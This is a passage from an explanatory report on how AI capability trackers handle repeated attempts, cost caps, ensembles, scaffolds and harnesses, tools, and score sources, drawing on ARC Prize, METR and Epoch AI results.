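A benchmark's average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@k. The three invented systems below all have a pass@1 of 30%.

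| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 49% | 50% |
| 30% on every task | 30% | 76% | 99.7% |

Repeated attempts make a system more likely to solve tasks that it sometimes solves, but they don't help with tasks that it never solves. GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so six attempts per task could raise its score on the full set of two-hour tasks to about two thirds at most.

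The same reasoning gives an upper bound on how much repeated attempts could lengthen a time horizon. METR uses the success rate of individual runs. If it instead counted a task as solved when any of six runs succeeded, a success rate of 11% per run would be enough for a 50% chance overall. Given the gap between METR's 80% and 50% horizons, its curve reaches 11% at tasks 8 to 15 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the change would add three to four doublings to the horizon at once. The actual gain would be smaller because models fail some tasks on every run. If METR applied the rule to every model, most of the gain would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope.

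Whether pass@k is a fair measure depends on who will identify the right answer. In a test, the grader has an answer key. But a person with sixteen different proofs and no way to tell which is valid is not much better off than a person with one. A hacker can see at once whether an exploit works, so pass@16 is easier to defend in cybersecurity than in most other fields.

### The limits that trackers set

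The ARC Prize Foundation spends at most $10,000 on one run of its semi-private test set, the tasks it uses for the verified leaderboard. This allows $100 for each of the 100 tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about $83 for each of the 120 in ARC-AGI-2. The foundation calculates the cost from the model's public retail price rather than the developer's own costs. It often tests several levels of reasoning, and when it leaves one out, it explains why. The rules of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 allow two answers for each task, so these scores are not strictly pass@1.

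The foundation publishes the score of a single run rather than an average over several, which saves money but makes the score noisier. For a score near 88% on 100 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 3 points, and random variation between runs adds to it. Two systems a few points apart on the leaderboard may therefore be equally good.

METR gives each run a token limit and a time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein put the limit at about 8 million tokens. He estimated that on the longer tasks this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. METR therefore aims for a budget large enough not to limit the model's performance, whereas ARC Prize sets a maximum cost.

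Epoch AI sets no common compute budget for the ECI, which uses each model's best setting on each benchmark. Its page *Included benchmarks* says this is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do, and that the index combines results only for models with the same name and release day. In early 2026, Mordi reported in the online magazine AIgazine that the best-setting rule had replaced an older practice of scoring each configuration separately. Epoch AI's statement of the rule gives no date, so Mordi's report is the only evidence here of when the rule changed.

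A best-setting rule can overstate a model's performance in two ways. The best setting may differ between benchmarks, in which case no single setting achieves the combined result. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high by chance. If five settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. An older model with one setting doesn't have this bias, so the trend could become slightly too steep as developers offer more effort levels, although real differences between settings are probably larger than the bias.

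### The o3 preview and its three prices

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores for the preview on the semi-private tasks:

| Samples per task | Tokens | Score | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $2,680 | $26 |
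| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens and gained 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points each time the number of tokens doubled. ARC Prize estimated that a person would solve the tasks for roughly $5 each. Only the smaller run met the $10,000 limit, and it took first place on the public leaderboard.

The costs in the table are revised estimates. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize had to estimate the costs, and it later revised its estimates twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first estimate for a run on 400 public tasks as $6,677. ARC Prize's page now shows $66,772 for the same run, a figure from March 2025, when ARC Prize switched to the price of the more expensive o1-pro. In December 2025 it switched again, to the price of o3-pro, and updated the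 other figures but not this one.

Dividing those costs by the run's 111 million tokens gives the price per token at each stage, which is enough to calculate the cost of the run that scored 75.7%.

| Price used from | Price per million tokens | Cost of the 75.7% run | Under $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | About $2,000 | Yes |
| March 2025 | About $600 | About $20,000 | No |
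| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | Yes |

If ARC Prize had applied its cap strictly at each price, this result would have been a record, stopped being one for almost nine months, and then become one again, even though the model, its answers and the number of tokens never changed. A tracker with a dollar limit therefore needs a rule for whether to use the price on the day of the test or the latest price.

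The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the public version for chat and products, and that users would get less test-time compute than the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but did not train the public version on them directly. The public version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

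At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right, but the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, which is lower than its score at low effort. ARC Prize left the high setting off the leaderboard, which seems right, since neither figure is a good estimate of what o3 could do. At medium effort, ARC Prize counted the 7 missing answers as wrong.

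A tracker that carried the preview's 87.5% over to the public o3 would therefore overstate the released model by more than 30 points.

### How far a cost cap moves the record

In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at about $12 per task. This beat the o3 preview at roughly 1/390 of the cost. A cost cap may delay the record by less than the 356 days between these two results, because a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think had already matched the o3 preview's 87.5% in November. Other models tested that autumn scored lower, including GPT-5 Pro at 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 80%.

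| Rule | First result of at least 87.5% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 20 December 2024 |
| $10,000 per run | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 18 November 2025 |
| $10,000 per run, no previews | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 |

The cap alone moves the date by 333 days (about 11 months), and excluding previews adds another 23. The November date is less certain than the December one because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the older tests, treats results marked "preview" as unofficial and bases some provisional costs on the price of Gemini 3 Pro.

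It is possible to estimate such a delay in advance from the rate at which prices fall. If the price of a given score falls by a factor of f each year, then

delay in years = log(cost of the run / cap) / log(f)

The larger o3 run cost 45.6 times the cap. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on science, mathematics and software benchmarks. At those rates, it would take 20 to 28 months for the same score to come within the cap. For the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, which implies a delay of 13 months. The actual delay was 11 months, close to the last estimate, but one case on a different benchmark is only a weak test of the formula.

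A cap can also make progress look faster. Without a limit, the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose from 87.5% to 90.5% between December 2024 and December 2025, a gain of 3 points. With the cap and the current price for o3, it rose from 75.7% to 90.5%, a gain of almost 15. Percentages are hard to compare near the top of a scale, but the log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) also rose 3.6 times as much under the cap. The uncapped series begins with a very expensive result that later systems mostly only matched. In the notation used earlier, u was large at the start of the year and zero at the end.

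### Mixed attempt counts in Epoch AI's cyber index

The index that put Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend combines benchmarks that allow different numbers of attempts per task, according to the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis. Most allow one attempt (pass@1), including AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of flawed programs that handle cryptocurrency, allows eight (pass@8). OpenAI's capture-the-flag set allows 12 (pass@12), and its simulated networks allow 16 (pass@16).

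The index estimates a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so if every model gets sixteen attempts, the scores are higher and the index treats the benchmark as easier, with little effect on how the models compare. But if the number of attempts varies between models on one benchmark, extra attempts would raise a model's estimated ability. Epoch AI avoids one version of this problem by treating OpenAI's older and newer capture-the-flag setups as two separate benchmarks.

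A subtler risk is that pass@1 and pass@16 are sensitive to different kinds of improvement. A task that a model solves 1% of the time counts as 15% at pass@16, and one it solves 5% of the time counts as 56%. Progress from 20% to 80% would make the model far more useful, but it raises the pass@16 score only from 97% to almost 100%. Making a model more reliable therefore improves mostly its results on pass@1 benchmarks, while getting it to solve harder tasks occasionally improves mostly its results on pass@16 benchmarks. The index is built on the assumption that a single ability score explains both kinds of improvement.

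Not every model has taken every benchmark. Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on only two benchmarks in a field to give a model a score for that field. Two models' positions could therefore depend on different mixes of attempt counts, especially if most of one model's results come from its developer's own tests.

OpenAI's description of its pass@12 score is also ambiguous. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each task and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". Under the standard formula, a task with one success in 16 attempts counts as 75%, because a quarter of the possible groups of 12 leave out that success. If "best set" means the most favourable group of 12, the task counts as 100%.

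None of this seems likely to explain most of Mythos Preview's lead. Epoch AI attributes much of the model's improvement to four sources. Three of them (ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks) use pass@1, and the fourth, SCONE-Bench, allows more attempts. Refitting the index without the benchmarks that allow more than one attempt would test this directly.

### Whether rising spending explains the gains

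If newer systems score higher mainly because evaluators or users spend more on them, a trend line partly measures budgets. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They first fitted the log-odds of each model's score to the date alone:

log-odds of score = a + b × date

They then added the logarithm of the cost of running the benchmark and measured how far b fell. On GPQA Diamond it fell by about half, so at a fixed cost, scores improved about half as fast as they did overall. It fell much less on a mathematics test and on SWE-bench Verified. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the price of reaching any given score fell.

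The half that disappears reflects more than test-time compute. A larger model costs more per token even if it reasons no longer than a small one, and the price also includes the provider's profit margin. The SWE-bench Verified result comes from only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond, but the difference between the benchmarks is still informative. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly raising the cost of using it.

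On METR's chart, a rising cost per task may only reflect longer tasks, because the tasks at a model's horizon get longer over time. A person also costs more for eight hours than for one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that computation should be expected to rise roughly in proportion to task length, and that this should not be confused with spending more on the same task. One way to tell the two apart is to compare how fast the horizon and the cost of a task at the horizon double. If both double every four months, the cost of AI work per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If the task cost doubles every three months instead, the cost per hour replaced doubles once a year, and a tenfold price advantage over people would last a little over three years.

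Rein expected the cost of running models on long tasks to matter eventually, and thought METR would then need to measure success and cost together. But he said the models of September 2025 were still so much cheaper than people that cost was not METR's main concern. His account fits Redwood Research's distinction better than the idea that developers had produced the trend by using ever larger budgets.

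A system's ability is hard to separate from the amount of computation it uses, because using a large budget well is itself an ability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, while older models gained less. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across mathematics, software and other fields, although the gains varied widely and their mathematics test had only 12 problems.

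### No limit, a fixed budget or the best score at each cost

Setting no limit suits a tracker of what AI can do at all, since a government or a large criminal group could afford far more compute than a typical evaluation uses. But there is no natural stopping point. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so the record may go to whoever pays for the largest run. A single such run can also make a trend look flat for the following year, as happened with the o3 result.

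Fixed budgets prevent this, but the measured rate of progress then depends on the budget chosen. Suppose an old model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 2 points with each doubling, while a model released a year later scores 40% and gains 5. The newer model is 10 points ahead at 1 million tokens and 25 points ahead at 32 million, so progress over the year looks two and a half times as fast at the larger budget. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues warn that evaluations with small fixed budgets may increasingly understate the capabilities of newer models.

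The unit of the budget also affects how much computation a system gets. A token limit gives a large model more computation than a small one. A dollar limit gives every system more computation as prices fall, so ARC Prize's $10,000 buys more each year. A dollar limit is still sensible for someone who wants to know what a given sum can buy.

The remaining convention is to report the best score at each cost. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) represents each AI system and each person as a curve s(x), the score reached by spending x. The inverse of the curve gives the cost of reaching a chosen score, which can be compared directly with what a person would charge. METR argues that a metric has to account for test-time scaling if extra spending brings high returns. ARC Prize already plots score against cost per task and connects the results for one model at different reasoning levels.

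A curve needs more runs than a single score, and it does not by itself give one rate of progress. A tracker can address this by drawing a separate trend at each of a few budgets, such as $1, $10 and $100 per task. For a dataset about the pace of AI, this is the best of the three conventions because it keeps the expensive results without letting them set the only trend line, and it shows whether progress is faster at low or high budgets.

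AISI's results suggest that an evaluator can keep costs manageable by making one long run, noting when each success occurred, and using those times to calculate the score at every smaller budget. These scores are only approximate, because a model that knows it has a small budget may work differently. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, and most of the expense comes from repeating them over many tasks.

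For older results, the tracker depends on what the evaluator recorded. To plot trends at different budgets, it needs the number of tokens and attempts, how the final answer was chosen, and the date of the prices used. ARC Prize published the token and sample counts for the o3 preview, so anyone can still recalculate the cost of those runs at any later price.

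## Whether ensembles, tools and agent software count

A test budget can cover longer reasoning, web searches, software that keeps notes and plans the work, or an ensemble, in which a program combines the answers of several models or several copies of one. All of these can raise a score without changing the underlying models, so a dataset's maintainers have to decide whether they are ranking models or whole systems.

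A language model on its own only continues text, so another program has to send it the task and collect the answer. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025, first version) defines an AI agent as a model plus a scaffold. METR's time horizons therefore measure the model and scaffold together, although METR lists them under model names.

### Ensembles in the ImageNet contest

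Researchers faced this choice long before language models. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, had an error of 18.2% on its own, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Averaging the predictions of five such networks cut the error to 16.4%, because networks trained separately make partly different mistakes. The winning entry averaged seven networks and reached 15.3%, but two of them had first trained on a larger collection of pictures, so the further drop was not due to averaging alone.

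Three years later, ResNet won with an ensemble of six networks and an error of 3.57%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, give 4.49% for their best single network. With three years between the contests, the average yearly fall in error is

1 − (later error / earlier error)^(1/3)

| 2012 result | 2015 result | Yearly fall in error | Time for the error to halve |
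|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 18.2% | One network, 4.49% | 37% | 17.8 months |
| Ensemble, 15.3% | Ensemble, 3.57% | 38% | 17.1 months |
| One network, 18.2% | Ensemble, 3.57% | 42% | 15.3 months |
| Ensemble, 15.3% | One network, 4.49% | 34% | 20.4 months |

The first two rows are nearly the same because ensembles cut the error by a similar proportion in both years, 16% in 2012 and 20% in 2015. At the single networks' pace, those cuts equalled about four and a half months of progress in 2012 and six in 2015. Either rule would have given a sound estimate of the rate if applied throughout, but switching between them partway would have distorted it. If single networks had improved at a steady 37% a year and a tracker had started counting ensembles in 2015, the error would have appeared to halve that year.

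The single-network figures come from a validation set and the ensemble figures from the contest's test set, but this matters little because Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the two differed by no more than 0.1 points. A bigger problem is that the single networks were tested differently in the two years. AlexNet averaged its predictions over ten crops of each photograph, while ResNet's 4.49% comes from a more elaborate procedure that also averages over several image sizes. With ten crops, ResNet's error was 5.71%, which reduces the yearly decline in single-network error from 37% to 32%. Mixing single networks with ensembles changes the rate by about as much. Readers could not detect this difference in testing from a label that gives only the number of networks.

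ResNet would have set the record in 2015 whether or not ensembles counted, because its single network beat every earlier ensemble that He and colleagues listed.

### Several models under one name

The ImageNet papers stated how many networks each entry combined. Users of commercial models today usually cannot see whether one copy or several answered a question, so for these models a rule against ensembles can in practice exclude only combinations that outsiders build. Chollet and colleagues expect general improvements in harnesses (scaffolds) to move behind the APIs of commercial systems eventually. A method that counted as an outside addition in 2025 could then become part of "the model" without any change in a tracker's rules.

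Claude Fable 5 is an unusual case of a visible combination of models, because Claude Opus 4.8 can answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

Whether a fallback model's answers count can decide who holds a record. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Fable 5 with the Opus 4.8 fallback first at 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in the test that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. At that rate, if Opus 4.8 answered one in fifteen of the refused questions correctly, excluding those answers would erase the 0.6-point lead.

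The combined score is the relevant one for a customer whose requests fall back to Opus 4.8 automatically. It does not isolate Fable 5's ability, but neither does counting refusals as wrong, because a refusal is not evidence that the model could not have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis names the fallback in the entry's label, so an analyst can at least exclude the row.

### ARC Prize's rules for tools and harnesses

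The ARC Prize Foundation gives models no tools by default, not even code execution. It rules out web search because a search could leak its unpublished tasks. If it allows a tool, the model's public configuration file must list that tool.

The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without an agent harness: the model receives a puzzle and returns an answer grid. The foundation wants people and AI systems to face the same procedure, so that nobody gains from extra information or strategy. It encourages others to build harnesses for these tests, but lists their results on its community leaderboard, which is largely unverified. Developers of exceptional open-source systems can apply for verification.

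In late 2025, ARC Prize added a category called "Model Refinements" for harnesses built on commercial models. Its first example was Poetiq's refinement loop for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Poetiq, the same loop gave a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, roughly twice the cost with Gemini. Chollet and colleagues observe that such harnesses have so far been specific to one kind of task, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would do on other kinds. ARC Prize also separates the systems from its Kaggle competition, which run under strict limits on computation.

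ARC-AGI-3 needs different rules because it consists of turn-based games that a model must explore without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. A game can take hundreds of actions, so the software must decide what the model remembers from one action to the next. The foundation uses two harnesses and reports them separately:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward.
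- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue.

### Two memory settings and a tripled score

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* showed the effect of these features. It examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the test. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

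OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, as in its own products, and ran the public games again. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test understated its models, but ARC Prize's own measurements of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and total costs on the semi-private tasks:

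| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

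The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter and no extended reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs were also cheaper, so extra computation does not explain the gap. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in the foundation's policy, yet ARC Prize calls the best score under each harness state of the art.

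TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used the Provider Adapter harness for one model and the Standard harness for the other. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

That comparison shows a gain of 92 points. The gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness and about 62 when both use retained reasoning and compaction, although the latter figure compares Sol's score on the public games with Astra's on the semi-private ones. Astra was a very large advance by any of these measures, but roughly a third or more of the 92-point gain came from changing the harness.

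Converting the harness gap into months of progress would be misleading. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and the next two OpenAI models scored 7.8% and 62.7%. Three scores that rise this abruptly do not establish a steady rate, and the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that the test can no longer measure how good the system is.

A strong harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% without it. Opus 5 is far behind Astra's 62.7% without the harness but level with Astra's best score with it. This figure is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's results because the company has a product to promote and a developer can tune a harness on the public games. But if the figure is accurate,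 near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 no longer require the strongest model.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Tools can add information as well as memory. According to a web summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points. With tools, the model could search the web, fetch pages and run code. It could also use up to 3 million tokens with compaction, so part of the gain may come from a larger token budget.

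With web access, a model may also find the answers instead of working them out. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for signs of retrieved answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Another tester with a shorter list of blocked sites could get a higher score from the same model, so the label "with tools" does not fully define the test conditions.

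The dated scores on AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* page can be used to convert the 7.9-point gap from tools roughly into months of progress. The best result with tools rose from 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March to 64.7% for Mythos Preview on 7 April. At that pace, the gap equals about six weeks of progress. The record did not rise again over the next two months, as Mythos 5 scored 64.5% on 9 June. At the average pace from March to June, the gap equals about four months. A range this wide is to be expected from so few scores, but even at the lower estimate, tools alone add the equivalent of about six weeks of progress.

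The rule can also change which results are records. If a table combined GPT-5.4 Pro's score with tools and Mythos Preview's score without them, Mythos Preview would appear 1.9 points behind instead of 6 points ahead. Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* to address this kind of confusion. Zoom notes that the official leaderboard, run by Scale AI, focuses on models without tools, and that many tables also mix scores on the full exam with those on its text-only questions.

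### How METR chooses a scaffold

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to run most models in the same agent software, a scaffold called modular-public, which it modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model. It tries the options on a small development set of tasks, fixes faults that cause misleading failures, then runs the chosen setup on a separate, larger test set. The options include Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

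Using a separate test set avoids the upward bias of reporting the best of several noisy scores. A scaffold may still be chosen because it scored well by chance on the development set, but that chance result does not inflate the published score.

Most of METR's measurements have used two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe works more like an ensemble. Before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. A ban on ensembles would be hard to apply to Triframe because it combines the copies' outputs at every step rather than by a vote on the final answer.

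METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant advantage for commercial coding agents over ReAct or Triframe, although many people had expected one. It compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the original data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which is weak evidence that Triframe was better for GPT-5 but is not statistically significant.

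METR also checked whether Claude Code had too few tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon. The transcripts showed other possible reasons why the commercial agents had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following its initial plan even after finding that the solution was poor. People normally supervise these agents and can correct such mistakes, but METR's tasks run without human input.

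A LessWrong post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical gain in 2025 came from harnesses rather than better models. Its author had overlooked METR's tests and found their result surprising. The post's argument may be compatible with METR's finding, because a coding agent could save its users a great deal of time by making supervision easier, without extending the length of task that the model can complete alone.

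METR's evidence has limits. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding agents, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did. METR doubts that the improvement would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still equal 131 days of progress at the rate METR estimated in January. Preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, using a single scaffold for every model would favour one company's models over the other's.

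METR's move from one scaffold for most models to a choice among several could make its trend slightly too steep, just as adding ensembles partway through the ImageNet contest would have. The close results for Claude Code and Codex suggest that the error is small, but they don't rule it out, because they compare today's options with each other, not with the scaffold METR used for its earlier models.

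### One fixed scaffold or the best available

The case for a fixed scaffold is that if two models run in the same software with the same tools, the tracker can attribute a difference in their scores to the models. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness for this reason, and adds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under such minimal conditions. A fixed scaffold also makes an old score easier to reproduce.

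But identical software does not affect every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, so they are not trained for a harness that discards it. A model trained differently might lose less performance. The comparison is still informative, but it partly measures how well each model works with that software. A fixed scaffold can also become outdated and leave the recorded frontier well below what developers can achieve with the same models.

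Using the best scaffold for each model avoids this problem and gives a better estimate of what AI can do. It is also closer to what customers get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company updated the Codex harness when it launched Astra, so its users received both at once.

It is hard to know when to stop looking for a better scaffold. Hundreds of developers may work on scaffolds for a popular model, while an evaluator spends only a day on a less popular one. The popular model's higher score would then partly reflect the extra engineering. Developers can also build a harness around one benchmark, as with the refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2, and the system may not perform as well on other work.

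Improved scaffolds also create a dating problem. Suppose a model comes out in January with a time horizon of 20 minutes, and a new scaffold raises this to 40 minutes in July. If the tracker replaces the score but keeps the model's date, its chart will show a 40-minute system six months too early. The tracker should instead add a second row dated July, when the system's last component became available. This requires a table that allows more than one row per model.

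### Separate series

The simplest remedy is to keep one series for a fixed scaffold and another for the best available system, as ARC Prize now does in part with its two harnesses. In an invented example, the best time horizon in a fixed scaffold rises from 1 hour to 8 hours over 12 months. The best available scaffold adds 10% to the older model's horizon but doubles the newer one's, so the second series rises from 1.1 hours to 16.

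| Series | First horizon | Last horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold throughout | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4.0 months |
| Best scaffold throughout | 1.1 hours | 16 hours | 3.1 months |
| Fixed at first, best at the end | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling time is 4.0 months for models run in the same software and 3.1 months for the best systems at each date. Both figures are correct. The mixed series gives 3.0 months, which measures neither trend. It is close to the rate for the best systems here because the best scaffold added so little to the older model's horizon. If the scaffold had doubled that horizon as well, both consistent series would have had a doubling time of 4.0 months, and the mixed series would still have given 3.0.

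Running two full series would roughly double the work of testing. METR already makes about 1,000 runs for each model and needs at least one or two weeks to finish an evaluation. The tracker could instead run both conditions on a few models a year. METR expects to keep repeating its comparison with commercial agents as new models appear. A growing ratio between the two scores would show that software accounts for part of the trend, and the tracker could then test more models both ways.

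A tracker can record, for each existing row, the scaffold and its version, the tools, and every model that contributed to the answer. An analyst could then separate the two series, except where a company combines models or tools behind its API without disclosing them.

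## Who measured the score, and on which version of the model

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. The maintainers of a trend dataset have to decide which figure to record and check that the version tested is the one the developer released.

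### Developers' scores and independent runs

The 10-point gap is more than three times Epoch AI's margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt, but could not find the exact cause because testers often do not publish their settings. Guessing alone scores 25% on this benchmark, and correcting for it widens the gap, with scores of 53% and 40%.

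An independent score can be less accurate than the developer's own. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, which is why Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the level of guessing. A developer knows how to prompt its own model and may avoid such failures. Epoch AI's advantage is that it uses consistent settings for every model and publishes the full record of most runs, so readers can check how it graded each answer.

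As with scaffolds, consistency matters more than accuracy for a trend. If developers' scores are always 10 points above independent ones, using either source for both models gives the right gain between them. A tracker that uses its own run for the first model and the developer's figure for the second would overstate the gain by 10 points.

Few results can be compared with a score from another party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, and 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. When a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the developers gave none of the settings that Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum for repeating a test, while the third parties gave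 about a sixth of them.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined how 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights compared those models with rivals. Only 8 reran every rival under the same conditions, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. A tracker that takes a whole table from a report with copied scores may therefore import results from several test set-ups.

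### Mixed sources in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias the ECI, which takes some scores from developers' reports. To limit the bias, Epoch AI adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which publish a model's score whether it is good or bad.

In an invented example, a model takes ten benchmarks, and its results vary around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5 index points. If the developer reports only the best four, their average will be about 4.5 points too high. Averaging in four independent scores that nobody selected, with equal weight, halves the error to about 2.2 points.

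A model can meet the index's four-benchmark minimum and still have a score that relies on developers' own figures. Epoch AI used such figures mainly for a set of older benchmarks, which it added to widen the range of difficulty. If those figures are inflated, the early part of the trend is probably too high and the measured growth slightly too slow.

Mixing sources works best when they cover different questions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that in the original model behind the index, splitting one set of questions into two entries of similar difficulty can roughly double that set's influence. Mixing sources also doesn't help if a developer has tuned its model to the benchmarks themselves, because an independent tester would get a high score too. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those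 models are behind.

### ARC Prize's test for verified scores

ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it has run the system on hidden tasks. It does not accept self-reported scores because they use different tasks and prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation sets extra conditions for open-source systems that it selects from its community leaderboard.

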